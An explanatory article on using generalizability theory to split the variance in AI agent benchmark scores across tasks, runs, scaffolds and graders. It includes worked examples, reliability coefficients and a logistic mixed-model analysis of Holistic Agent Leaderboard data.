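# Decomposing variance in agent evaluations across tasks, runs, scaffolds and graders

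## What an agent's score depends on, and where the theory comes from

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web, and uses each result to choose the next step. Developers compare agents by giving them the same set of tasks, called a benchmark, and reporting the percentage each one completes. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that dates from the 1960s, is a way to work out how much of the difference between two such percentages comes from the agents and how much from the test conditions.

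In the benchmark table that Anthropic published with its model Claude Fable 5.1, the older Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%. Agents on this benchmark have to plan a scientific investigation and carry it out in a computer terminal. The software company Vellum, reporting the table, gave a standard error (the typical size of a chance movement in a score) of 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points per model, which is larger than the 2.3-point gap between the two scores.

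GPT-5.6 Sol might have come out ahead if the benchmark had included a few more tasks that suit it, or if Anthropic had rerun both models on the same tasks or used different software to run them. An agent rarely takes the same path twice, so its score can change between runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0% in Anthropic's own set-up and 30.0% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses Anthropic's Claude Code program and three attempts per task.

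Lastly, a different way of scoring can change the result a lot. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test by the company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, many of which Fable 5 refused to answer. Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Vals AI let Claude Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions, and 94th with 55.56% when it counted the refusals as failures.

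### From a run to a leaderboard entry

The *model* is the underlying language model at a stated setting for how much it reasons before answering. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 22 agent benchmarks, treats GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as different models.

A model alone only produces text. The *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that turns the text into actions. It supplies the prompts and tools, keeps track of what has happened so far, carries out the model's commands and feeds the results back. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both scaffolds. A *system* is a particular model running in a particular scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses "agent" to mean the harness and the model together, while Hardy and colleagues note that some researchers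 use it for the scaffold alone.

A *task* is one problem with defined inputs and a success criterion, and a *run* (Anthropic calls it a trial) is one attempt at it by one system. Two runs can differ because the model's output is partly random, and an early mistake can compound over dozens of steps.

The *grader* turns a run into a score. It may be a test suite, a fixed rule, a person or a second language model that acts as judge. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real issues from popular Python projects, the grader runs the project's tests, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. Such graders are cheap to run and repeatable, but they can still be wrong. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight for a simulated customer and found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better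 than the expected answer, but the grader recorded a failure. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, found a subtler fault in which a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location.

In the simplest case, the grader records 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the leaderboard score is the average over all tasks. Hardy and colleagues analysed a version of SWE-bench Verified with 50 tasks. With one run per task, changing a single verdict moves the score by two percentage points, about the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With three runs per task, it moves the score by two-thirds of a percentage point.

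Averaging over runs is also a choice. A system that passes three-quarters of its runs on a task will pass three runs in a row about 42% of the time and at least one of three about 98% of the time. Most leaderboards report pass@1, the success rate on a first try, but the other two figures are legitimate answers to different questions.

### One error term, and then several

Psychologists had to deal with unstable scores long before anyone tested software this way. Their first systematic answer, classical test theory, grew out of work that Charles Spearman published in 1904. It rests on one equation:

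score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average they would get over infinitely many independent repetitions of the test. Everything that moves a single result away from that average is combined into one error term. A test is reliable to the extent that the spread of scores between people comes from differences in their true scores rather than from error.

Which sources of variation count as error depends on how one measures reliability. If a school gives the same test on two days, changes from day to day count as error, but the choice of questions does not, because the questions stay the same. If it gives a different form of the test on the second day, both count. If it gives one test once and checks how well the questions agree with each other, only the choice of questions counts. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National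 Council on Measurement in Education, notes that using a different form on the second day almost always gives the lowest figure of the three, and checking agreement within a single test gives the highest. All three figures are called reliability. Similarly, getting nearly the same score when rerunning an agent on the same 50 tasks does not show that the score would hold on other tasks, because the rerun contains no information about how the agent would do on another 50.

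Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser, then at the University of Illinois, built a theory around this problem. Others had already seen that the meanings of "true score" and "error" depend on what the investigator is interested in. Their 1963 article, *Theory of Generalizability*, made that dependence explicit for tests with one source of error. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) extended the method to several sources at once, and a 1972 book they wrote with Nanda gave the full treatment. According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), most researchers date the theory from the book, although the research behind it was mainly done in the 1960s and its roots arguably go back to the 1920s.

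The new theory kept the idea of an average over repetitions but split the error by cause. It used the analysis of variance, a statistical technique that divides the spread in a set of numbers among the factors that produced it.

An early application shows why splitting the variance is useful. In 1978 Gleser and two colleagues studied the psychological impairment of people who had lived through a disaster. Two interviewers each questioned the same 20 survivors, and two raters scored the interviews. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) reproduces the results for anxiety. Real differences between survivors contributed 1.84 to the variance of the scores. The interviewers' inconsistency from one survivor to the next contributed 1.82, and the raters' inconsistency only 0.27. A third interviewer would therefore have improved the measurement more than a third rater, which classical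 theory could not have shown because it has a single error term.

### The terms of the theory

In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan introduces the vocabulary with a writing test. An investigator called Smith wants to know how well students write, so she has several raters mark each student's essays on several prompts. The students are the *object of measurement*, which is what the scores are meant to describe. Prompts and raters are *facets*, meaning conditions of measurement that could have been different without making the score any less acceptable to Smith.

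Smith decides how different the prompts and raters can be. She might accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater, while another investigator might want high school teachers. Her *universe of generalization* is the full set of prompts and raters over which she wants her conclusion to hold, and a student's *universe score* is the student's average over that set. Shavelson and Webb explain that the term replaced "true score" because a student has a separate universe score for each universe that someone might care about.

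For an agent benchmark, the main facets are the task, the run, the scaffold and the grader. Some benchmarks have others. In τ-bench, which tests customer service, the simulated customer is also a facet, because a different language model could have played the part. For a coding benchmark, the universe of generalization might be all bug-fixing tasks of a certain kind, attempted in any scaffold that engineers now use and graded by any competent test suite. A model's universe score is its success rate across that whole universe. Nobody can observe the universe score, so the benchmark score estimates it from a sample.

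A universe score is an average over the conditions that the evaluator chose to accept. If every acceptable grader passes code that merely looks finished, the universe score is too high, and no analysis of variance will reveal the error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

The object of measurement needs more thought for agents than for students, because it can be the model or the system. Suppose one model does unusually well in Claude Code and poorly elsewhere. This is an *interaction*, which means that a condition helps some models more than others. The good fit belongs in the score if a company is choosing a system to install, but it is error if someone wants to rank models regardless of scaffold. Hardy and colleagues make choosing the object of measurement the first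 step of any analysis. They found that rankings of systems were much more reliable than rankings of models based on the same leaderboard data.

A facet is *random* when the conditions in the test represent a larger set, and *fixed* when repeating the test would use exactly the same conditions. In Brennan's example, a second investigator, Jones, uses Smith's data but intends to keep the same prompts every time. Jones gets a higher reliability from the same data because the choice of prompts is no longer a source of error, but he can't conclude anything about how the students would write on other prompts.

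A company that will only ever use one scaffold can treat that facet as fixed, but this isn't justified for a leaderboard meant to show which model is best in general. At least one facet must be left to vary, because fixing them all would make the error zero by definition, and Brennan remarks that no measurement procedure is that precise.

The remaining two terms describe how the conditions of different facets are combined. In a *crossed* design, every condition of one facet occurs with every condition of the other, as when every rater marks the essays on every prompt. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) includes a small crossed design for agents, in which three models were each run in all four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, on the same 15 tasks. In a *nested* design, each condition of one facet occurs with only one condition of another, as when each prompt has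 its own set of raters. Tasks are nested within benchmarks, since no τ-bench task appears in SWE-bench.

Nesting saves work, but it merges effects that a crossed design keeps apart. If each task has its own judge, a hard task and a harsh judge look the same in the data. The worst version for agents is when each laboratory's model runs only in that laboratory's scaffold. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 23.8%. No calculation can separate the models' contribution to that one-point difference from the scaffolds'.

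Running every model in one scaffold makes the comparison even but does not solve this problem, because the evaluator still cannot tell a generally strong model from one that happens to suit that scaffold. The NCME slides call this "the problem of one". Nobody can estimate how much a facet matters from a single condition of it, and reliability figures that leave the facet out are biased.

The theory has two stages. A *G study* (generalizability study) uses data in which the facets vary to estimate how much variance each source contributes. These amounts are called *variance components*. Brennan recommends a large, fully crossed G study where possible, because its results can then be used for the widest range of later designs. A *D study* (decision study) uses the components to predict how reliable another design would be, such as one with twice as many tasks and half as many runs. Gleser and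 colleagues used "D study" slightly differently, to mean collecting the scores that would be used to make a decision, as when a college relies on a test publisher's reliability figures to judge its own applicants' scores. Recent work on AI mostly uses the term for the prediction. The prediction is a coefficient between 0 and 1, with one coefficient for claims about rankings and another for claims about the level of a score.

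### Why the theory reached AI evaluation

The error bar beside a benchmark score normally covers only variation from the choice of tasks, from differences between runs, or from both. According to Hardy and colleagues, earlier research on agent reliability mostly took a fixed agent and checked whether it behaved the same way over repeated runs or after small changes to the prompt. A system can pass that check perfectly in one scaffold and still rank several places lower in another.

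The largest source of variance also determines what to spend money on. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter opens with an example in which the ranking of ten models changes after a colleague repeats the evaluation with a slightly different prompt template, a different random seed and different human graders. If the graders caused the change, adding questions to the benchmark will not make the ranking more stable.

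Researchers have since applied the theory to AI, with different objects of measurement. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) takes models as the object and treats four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks as random facets, to find out whether a model would keep its position if the scaffolds or benchmarks changed. Hardy and colleagues analyse about 30,000 agent runs, with the model as the object in some calculations and the system in others. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to mark language learners' work, again takes a student's answer as the object. The language model is a facet in that design, as the raters were in Smith's.

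## How score variance is split, with a worked example

The calculation starts from a single score: the result of one model on one task, in one scaffold, under one grader. On a pass-or-fail benchmark this score is 1 or 0. Generalizability theory treats it as a sum of effects:

score = grand mean + model + task + scaffold + grader + model×task + model×scaffold + model×grader + interactions without the model + residual

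The grand mean is the average score over every model, task, scaffold and grader in the universe of generalization. The next four terms are *main effects*, which raise or lower a score by the same amount whatever the other conditions are. The model effect is a model's universe score minus the grand mean. The task effect is how much easier or harder a task is than average, the scaffold effect is how much a scaffold helps models in general, and the grader effect is how lenient a grader is.

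An interaction is the part of a combined result that the main effects do not account for. Here are some invented pass rates for two models in two scaffolds, over many tasks:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 48% | 55% |
| Model B | 42% | 48% | 45% |
| Average | 52% | 48% | 50% |

Model A is 5 points above the grand mean and scaffold X is 2 points above it, so the main effects alone would put A in X at 57%. The actual figure is 62%, and the extra 5 points are the model×scaffold interaction. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports a similar case on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. A scaffold from the software company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but gave GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. GPT-4o reached 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

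The other interactions work the same way. Stanford AIMS Lab gives two examples of a model×task interaction: a model that has memorised a particular question, and a question that is easy for one family of models. A model×grader interaction would arise if a judge preferred the writing style of one developer's models.

The residual contains everything else, including the luck of a particular run and any interaction among three or more conditions. If each model attempts each task once, in one scaffold, the residual also includes any special aptitude a model has for a task, and only repeated runs can separate that aptitude from luck. Bulut's interaction term has a similar problem. Where a model and a scaffold ran together only once, the term also includes run-to-run noise and anything else peculiar to that submission, such as a newer version of the scaffold.

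The theory assumes that the effects are uncorrelated, so the variance components add up to the total variance of a single score. The model component, for example, is the variance of universe scores across models.

### What cancels when two models take the same test

Suppose models A and B attempt the same task in the same scaffold under the same grader. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

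A's score − B's score = (model A − model B) + (A×task − B×task) + (A×scaffold − B×scaffold) + (A×grader − B×grader) + (A's residual − B's residual)

The task, scaffold and grader effects cancel because each was the same in both scores. Interactions that don't involve the model, such as the one between task and scaffold, cancel too. The real difference between the models remains, along with the residuals and the interactions that involve the model.

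In the table above, both models get the 2-point benefit of scaffold X, so it doesn't affect the gap between them, but the interaction does. A's lead over B averages 10 points, but it is 20 points with scaffold X and zero with scaffold Y.

Similarly, a more generous grader can raise every score without changing the ranking. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a judge who awards 4s and 5s where another awards 2s and 3s, though both put the models in the same order.

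Hardy and colleagues point out that main effects cancel only if the models share conditions and each condition has the same weight in both averages. If A runs in Claude Code and B in Codex, the two scaffold effects differ and both remain in the gap between the models' scores. The same happens with task effects if the models attempt different tasks. Even with shared tasks, the models' scores can't differ on a task that every model fails, and on the 0-to-1 scale this lost difference counts as part of the model×task interaction.

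### Two kinds of error and two coefficients

A leaderboard entry is an average of many scores, and the average of *n* independent draws has 1/*n* of the variance of one draw. Brennan's teaching module therefore divides each variance component by the number of conditions of every facet in its name. The model×task component is divided by the number of tasks, and the residual by the number of tasks times the number of scaffolds times the number of graders. The model component is not divided, because every score in the average belongs to the same model.

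Adding a second scaffold therefore does not change the model×task term, because if the tasks happen to suit model A, they suit it in both scaffolds.

Absolute error is the difference between a model's observed score and its universe score. It contains every term in the sum except the grand mean and the model effect. Relative error concerns a model's standing among the others. It is the difference between the model's observed distance from the average of all models and its true distance from that average. Taking distances from the average removes whatever the models share, just as subtracting B from A did, so only the interactions with the model and the residual are left. In terms of variances:

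relative error variance = model×task ÷ tasks + model×scaffold ÷ scaffolds + model×grader ÷ graders + residual ÷ (tasks × scaffolds × graders)

absolute error variance = relative error variance + task ÷ tasks + scaffold ÷ scaffolds + grader ÷ graders

The second line would also include the interactions among tasks, scaffolds and graders if there were any. Each kind of error has its own coefficient:

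Eρ² = model variance ÷ (model variance + relative error variance)

Φ = model variance ÷ (model variance + absolute error variance)

The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², suits claims such as "A is better than B", while the dependability coefficient, Φ, suits claims such as "A passes at least half of tasks like these". Φ is never larger than Eρ², because the two have the same numerator and the denominator of Φ includes additional variances, which cannot be negative. They are equal only if all the additional variances are zero, which would require every task to be equally hard, every scaffold equally helpful and every grader equally strict.

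If someone repeated the evaluation with new tasks, scaffolds and graders, the correlation between the models' old and new scores would be about Eρ².

### An invented example

This example uses a hypothetical G study of a coding benchmark in which each run scores 0 or 1. The second column of the table below lists its variance components, and any interaction not listed is zero. The planned evaluation uses 100 tasks, one scaffold and one grader, with one run per task.

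| Source | Component | Divide by | Result | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.010 | – | 0.0100 | signal |
| Task | 0.050 | 100 | 0.0005 | absolute error |
| Scaffold | 0.003 | 1 | 0.0030 | absolute error |
| Grader | 0.002 | 1 | 0.0020 | absolute error |
| Model×task | 0.060 | 100 | 0.0006 | relative and absolute error |
| Model×scaffold | 0.004 | 1 | 0.0040 | relative and absolute error |
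| Model×grader | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 | relative and absolute error |
| Residual | 0.100 | 100 | 0.0010 | relative and absolute error |

The components add up to 0.23. Pass-or-fail scores with an average of *p* have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so this total corresponds to an average pass rate of about 36% or 64%. The square root of the model component is 0.10, so models typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points.

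The relative error variance is 0.0006 + 0.0040 + 0.0010 + 0.0010 = 0.0066, so

Eρ² = 0.010 ÷ (0.010 + 0.0066) = 0.60

The task, scaffold and grader effects add 0.0055, which brings the absolute error variance to 0.0121, so

Φ = 0.010 ÷ (0.010 + 0.0121) = 0.45

The square root of the absolute error variance is 0.11, so a model that scores 55% has a standard error of 11 points and a 68% confidence interval of 44% to 66% for its universe score. A score of 55% would be weak evidence that the model passes at least half of such tasks.

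A comparison of two models includes the errors in both scores, so the variance of the gap is twice 0.0066 and its standard error is 11.5 points. If model A is really 10 points better than model B and the errors follow a normal distribution, B will score higher about one time in five.

Model×task and the residual are the two largest components for a single score, but after averaging over 100 tasks they contribute only 0.0016 of the 0.0066. The model×scaffold component starts at one-fifteenth the size of model×task, but nothing reduces it, so it becomes the largest source of relative error.

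This affects what a larger evaluation can achieve. The next table shows a small D study that uses a separate run for every combination of task, scaffold and grader.

| Design | Runs per model | Relative error variance | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 scaffold, 1 grader | 100 | 0.00660 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 scaffold, 1 grader | 1,000 | 0.00516 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 100 tasks, 2 scaffolds, 2 graders | 400 | 0.00335 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

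Using ten times as many tasks raises Eρ² by only 0.06. Even an unlimited number of tasks could not raise it above 0.67, because the model×scaffold and model×grader terms would remain. Hardy and colleagues prove that, in general, adding tasks removes only the error terms that involve tasks.

Adding a second scaffold and a second grader raises Eρ² more with fewer than half as many runs. Most of the gain comes from the second scaffold, which alone would raise Eρ² to 0.71, while the second grader alone would raise it to 0.64. Having both graders score the same runs would require fewer runs, but their scores would share each run's random variation. If the whole residual were run-to-run variation, Eρ² would be 0.74 instead of 0.75.

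Classical test theory would have given a very different forecast. Its standard formula for predicting the reliability of a longer test, Spearman–Brown, has a single error term and divides all of it by the factor by which the test is lengthened. For ten times as many tasks, it predicts a rise from 0.60 to 0.94. The difference is smaller for the writing test in Brennan's module. Doubling the prompts from three to six should raise reliability from 0.74 to 0.85 according to the formula, but the separate components give 0.82, because extra prompts don't reduce the error from raters disagreeing about particular students.

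These figures depend on knowing the variance components. The components are harder to estimate than this example suggests when a real leaderboard has missing combinations and pass-or-fail scores.

### Changing the object from model to system

So far, scaffold variance has counted as error. When an evaluation compares whole systems, each a model with its scaffold, as it does for a company choosing which one to install, the scaffold and model×scaffold components count as signal.

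In the example, the signal becomes 0.010 + 0.003 + 0.004 = 0.017. With 100 tasks and one grader, the relative error variance (model×task, model×grader and the residual) falls to 0.0026. Eρ² rises from 0.60 to 0.87, and Φ rises from 0.45 to 0.77.

The evaluation itself has not improved. Signal and absolute error still add up to 0.0221, the same total as when the model was the object of measurement. The only change is that 0.007 of it now counts as signal instead of error.

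The same shift explains why Hardy and colleagues found rankings of systems much more reliable than rankings of models. Across the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public set of agent results maintained by a group at Princeton University, their estimates of Eρ² ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Even when the top system on such a leaderboard is reliably the best system, its rank is much weaker evidence that it contains the best model.

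### Fixed and random conditions

Treating a facet as fixed, with the same conditions on every repeat, also moves variance from error to signal, but for a different reason. Huebner, Skar and Huang explain in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* that the interaction between the object and the fixed facet is added to the signal, still divided by the number of conditions, because the universe score is now an average over only those conditions. The facet's main effect drops out because it is the same on every repeat.

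For the original design in the example, with the model as the object, fixing different facets gives these results:

| What stays the same on a repeat | Signal | Relative error variance | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the conditions | 0.0100 | 0.0066 | 0.60 |
| The tasks | 0.0106 | 0.0060 | 0.64 |
| The scaffold | 0.0140 | 0.0026 | 0.84 |
| The scaffold and the grader | 0.0150 | 0.0016 | 0.90 |
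| The tasks, the scaffold and the grader | 0.0156 | 0.0010 | 0.94 |

All five coefficients describe the same scores, and each is correct for a different claim. The last one applies only to new runs of an otherwise identical test. In Brennan's writing test, holding the prompts fixed raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88.

For tasks, the US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction, calling performance on the questions in a benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the broader set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST warns that the two can differ and need different calculations.

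The theory has no rule for which facets to fix. Lee and Harris (2025) write in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that no definition of a repeat is universally correct, and that the investigator has to choose one that fits the intended use of the scores. The coefficient then has to match that choice.

An evaluator can also fix a facet unintentionally, by collecting data under only one condition of it. *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) works out how this affects the coefficient. An analysis of such data counts both the object's variance and the variance of its interaction with the facet as signal. In the example, an evaluator with data from only one scaffold and one grader would estimate the model variance as 0.015 instead of 0.010 and report a coefficient of 0.90. If the claim is about models in general, the correct coefficient is 0.60.

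More data of the same kind makes the mistake worse. With 1,000 tasks, the reported coefficient would be 0.99, while the right one would be 0.66. Repeating the study with a different scaffold each time doesn't help if each study is analysed separately. Brennan describes organisations that defend their essay scoring with a long list of high correlations between raters. Each correlation comes from a study with a single prompt, so all of them are inflated in the same way. He applies the same reasoning to tests that rely on a single automated scoring engine. His remedy is an additional study, which can be smaller than the main one, with at least two conditions of the facet.

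### The objection that nobody samples scaffolds

Treating scaffolds as random seems to require a population of scaffolds and a random draw from it, and no benchmark has either. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that scaffolds are "selected artifacts" which engineers often develop together with the benchmark. Each benchmark in their leaderboard data has only two or three scaffolds, usually a general-purpose one and one built for that benchmark. The variance between two scaffolds chosen for being different may not resemble the variance among the scaffolds that engineers use.

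The simplest reply is to treat the scaffold as fixed. This removes the need for an imaginary population of scaffolds and raises the coefficient in the example to 0.84. But it also narrows the claim to A beating B in this particular scaffold, so readers who use another scaffold learn little from it. The objection still applies for anyone who wants to generalise beyond that scaffold.

Whether to treat scaffolds as fixed or random therefore depends more on the claim than on how researchers chose them. If *Safety Under Scaffolding* had treated its four scaffolds as fixed, it could not have answered its question about whether models keep their positions in other scaffolds. Treating scaffolds as random also does not strictly require drawing them at random. Huebner and colleagues quote a definition by the measurement theorist Michael Kane and co-authors, which accepts a sample that is plausibly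 "random or representative".

Their own data illustrate this test. Two raters marked 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren on eight scales, such as organisation, vocabulary and spelling. Experts had designed the scales to cover the important aspects of a text, not drawn them at random. The eight scales might be the complete set, and so fixed, for a claim about writing in first-language education. But teachers of a second language would probably have included finer distinctions in grammar, so the scales are one possible set among several for a claim about writing in general.

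An evaluator who wants to rank models in general also has to treat scaffolds as random and argue that the ones in the study resemble those readers will use. This argument is weak with two hand-picked scaffolds, and the resulting coefficient is a rough estimate. It is still closer to what the evaluator wants to know than the 0.84, which leaves out the variation between scaffolds.

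## Estimating the components from incomplete, pass-or-fail data

The worked example above took its variance components as given, but a real G study has to estimate them from scores.

### The method for a complete table

The textbook method needs a complete table, in which every model has attempted every task. This invented one has four models and five tasks, with one run per cell:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
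|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The models' averages have a variance of 0.067. With only five tasks, even four equally good models would have somewhat different averages, so part of this variance is error. To find out how much, an analyst compares each score with the score predicted from the averages. Model A is 0.30 above the grand mean and task 5 is 0.25 below it, so the prediction for A on task 5 is 0.55. The actual score is 0, which leaves a residual of −0.55. The squared residuals of all 20 cells add up to 2, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 12 gives a residual variance of 0.167.

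Each model's average covers five tasks, so the residual contributes 0.167 / 5 = 0.033 to the variance of the averages, which is half of the total of 0.067. The other half is the model component, so Eρ² for this five-task test is 0.5. The same steps applied to the task averages give a task component of 0.083.

Textbooks present this calculation in terms of mean squares. A mean square is the variance of a set of averages multiplied by the number of scores in each average. With one run per cell, the expected values are:

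expected mean square for models = residual + number of tasks × model variance

expected mean square for tasks = residual + number of models × task variance

expected mean square for the residual = residual

The analyst sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves for the variances. Stanford AIMS Lab derives these equations for scores of 0 and 1, assuming only that the models and tasks are random samples, so pass-or-fail data does not rule the method out.

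The subtraction can produce a negative variance. Suppose model A had failed task 4 and model D had passed task 5. The models' averages would be 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.013. The residual alone would be expected to produce a variance of 0.038, so the estimated model component would be −0.025. The estimate is negative because the averages happened to differ less than the residual alone would usually make them differ.

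A variance component is estimated as the difference between two noisy quantities, so the estimate can be negative even though a true variance cannot. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025) notes that a larger sample may solve the problem and that analysts often set negative estimates to zero. Setting the model component to zero makes Eρ² zero, while setting an interaction with the model to zero removes a source of error and raises Eρ².

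Adding a second facet requires more subtractions. In Brennan's equations for two crossed facets, here tasks and scaffolds, the model component is the mean square for models, minus the mean squares for model×task and model×scaffold, plus the residual mean square, all divided by the number of tasks times the number of scaffolds. With only two or three scaffolds, the model×scaffold mean square is a rough estimate, so even a complete table can give an imprecise result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* applied such equations to five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and got a coefficient of 0.25 with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88.

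### What is missing from a leaderboard

According to the tutorial *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses*, mean squares are enough only when the design is balanced and no data are missing. If two models ran in different scaffolds, the equations above count the difference between scaffolds as model variance.

The main dataset that Hardy and colleagues analyse has this problem throughout. It contains 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks:

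| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Models | Scaffolds | Model–scaffold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Time-consuming web searches | 33 | 18 | 2 | 30 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing results of scientific papers | 45 | 34 | 3 | 56 |
| GAIA | Questions that need browsing, files and code | 165 | 21 | 2 | 34 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Errands on live websites | 300 | 13 | 2 | 23 |
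| SciCode | Research programming | 65 | 17 | 3 | 37 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific data analysis | 102 | 19 | 2 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing issues in Python projects | 50 | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| τ-bench Airline | Airline customer service | 50 | 23 | 3 | 42 |
| USACO | Programming-contest problems | 307 | 13 | 2 | 14 |

The scaffold counts add up to 21 set-ups. If all 54 models had run in each one, HAL would have 1,134 entries, but it has 287. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. On USACO, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds. An interaction between models and scaffolds can be detected only if at least two models have run in the same two scaffolds, so the USACO results contain no direct evidence about it.

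Pass-or-fail scores cause a separate problem when many models score close to 0% or 100%. Effects in percentage points can't simply add up near these limits, because a scaffold that adds 10 points to the score of a model at 50% can't add 10 points to the score of a model at 95%.

### A logistic mixed model, step by step

Hardy and colleagues deal with both problems by modelling the chance of a pass. They first convert the chance *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). On this scale, no sum of effects can push the chance below 0% or above 100%. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of 2.2. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a chance of 50% to 73%, but a chance of 90% only to 96%.

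For a single benchmark, the model is:

log-odds of a pass = intercept + task + model + scaffold + task×model + task×scaffold + model×scaffold

A pooled version for all nine benchmarks adds a benchmark effect and the interactions of benchmark with model, with scaffold and with the model–scaffold pair. Grader effects are left out because HAL has only one set of grades.

The analysis treats each effect as a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, whose variance is the variance component. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it combines a fixed intercept with these random effects. In the pooled fit, the intercept is −1.95, so an average model has a 12% chance of passing an average task when all the other effects are zero. The standard deviation across models is 0.78, and a model one standard deviation above average has a 24% chance.

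The residual needs a different treatment, because a verdict is either a pass or a fail. One can picture a run as a pass whenever its log-odds plus a random draw is greater than zero. If the draw comes from a standard logistic distribution, the chance of a pass is exactly the one that the log-odds imply. The variance of this distribution is π²/3, or about 3.29. Hardy and colleagues do not estimate it from the data, and nobody could. Doubling every effect, the intercept and the random draw would leave every verdict the same, so the analyst has to choose a unit, and fixing the residual at π²/3 does that. The other components are then in the same unit, and Eρ² for ranking models on one benchmark is:

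Eρ² = model ÷ (model + task×model ÷ tasks + model×scaffold ÷ scaffolds + 3.29 ÷ (tasks × scaffolds))

The method is Bayesian, so each standard deviation also needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. Hardy and colleagues use the positive half of a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5. Half of its probability lies below 1.9, but it also gives some probability to much larger values. The prior hardly matters for the task effects because there are 1,117 tasks, and their standard deviation has a 95% interval of 2.25 to 2.58. The interval for the scaffold effects is much wider, from 0.06 to 1.74, because there are only 13 scaffolds.

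Finally, a sampling algorithm generates thousands of sets of components compatible with both the data and the priors. Hardy and colleagues keep 3,750 of these *posterior draws* for the pooled model. They calculate the reliability from each draw and report the median and an interval.

Calculating Eρ² once from the average components is quicker than calculating it for each draw, but it can mislead. Suppose the model variance is 0.6 in every draw, while the model×scaffold variance is 0.1 in half of them and 2.3 in the other half. With one scaffold and very many tasks, Eρ² is 0.86 in half the draws and 0.21 in the rest. The average components would give a single value of 0.33, which hides how uncertain the estimate is.

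### Which overlaps separate which components

An analyst can separate two components only if some runs share the condition behind one of them without sharing the condition behind the other. A generally strong model does well on every benchmark, while a benchmark×model effect helps it on one. If each model had run on a single benchmark, the two effects would look identical, and the data would determine only their sum. HAL's overlaps vary a lot in strength:

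| To separate | The data need | HAL has |
|---|---|---|
| Model from benchmark×model | The same model on several benchmarks | Nine models on all nine benchmarks, others on some |
| Scaffold from benchmark×scaffold | The same scaffold on several benchmarks | HAL Generalist on eight, Browser-Use on two |
| Model from model×scaffold | The same model in several scaffolds | 42 of the 54 models |
| Model×scaffold from benchmark×model×scaffold | The same pair on several benchmarks | Only pairs with HAL Generalist or Browser-Use |
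| Task×model from the residual | Several runs by the same model on the same task | About two-thirds of task–model combinations |

HAL provides reasonably good evidence on models. But its evidence on how a scaffold's effect changes between benchmarks comes from only two scaffolds, mostly HAL Generalist. Hardy and colleagues argue that these overlaps are enough to separate the components in principle, but acknowledge that there is less evidence for the model×scaffold component than for the model and benchmark×model components.

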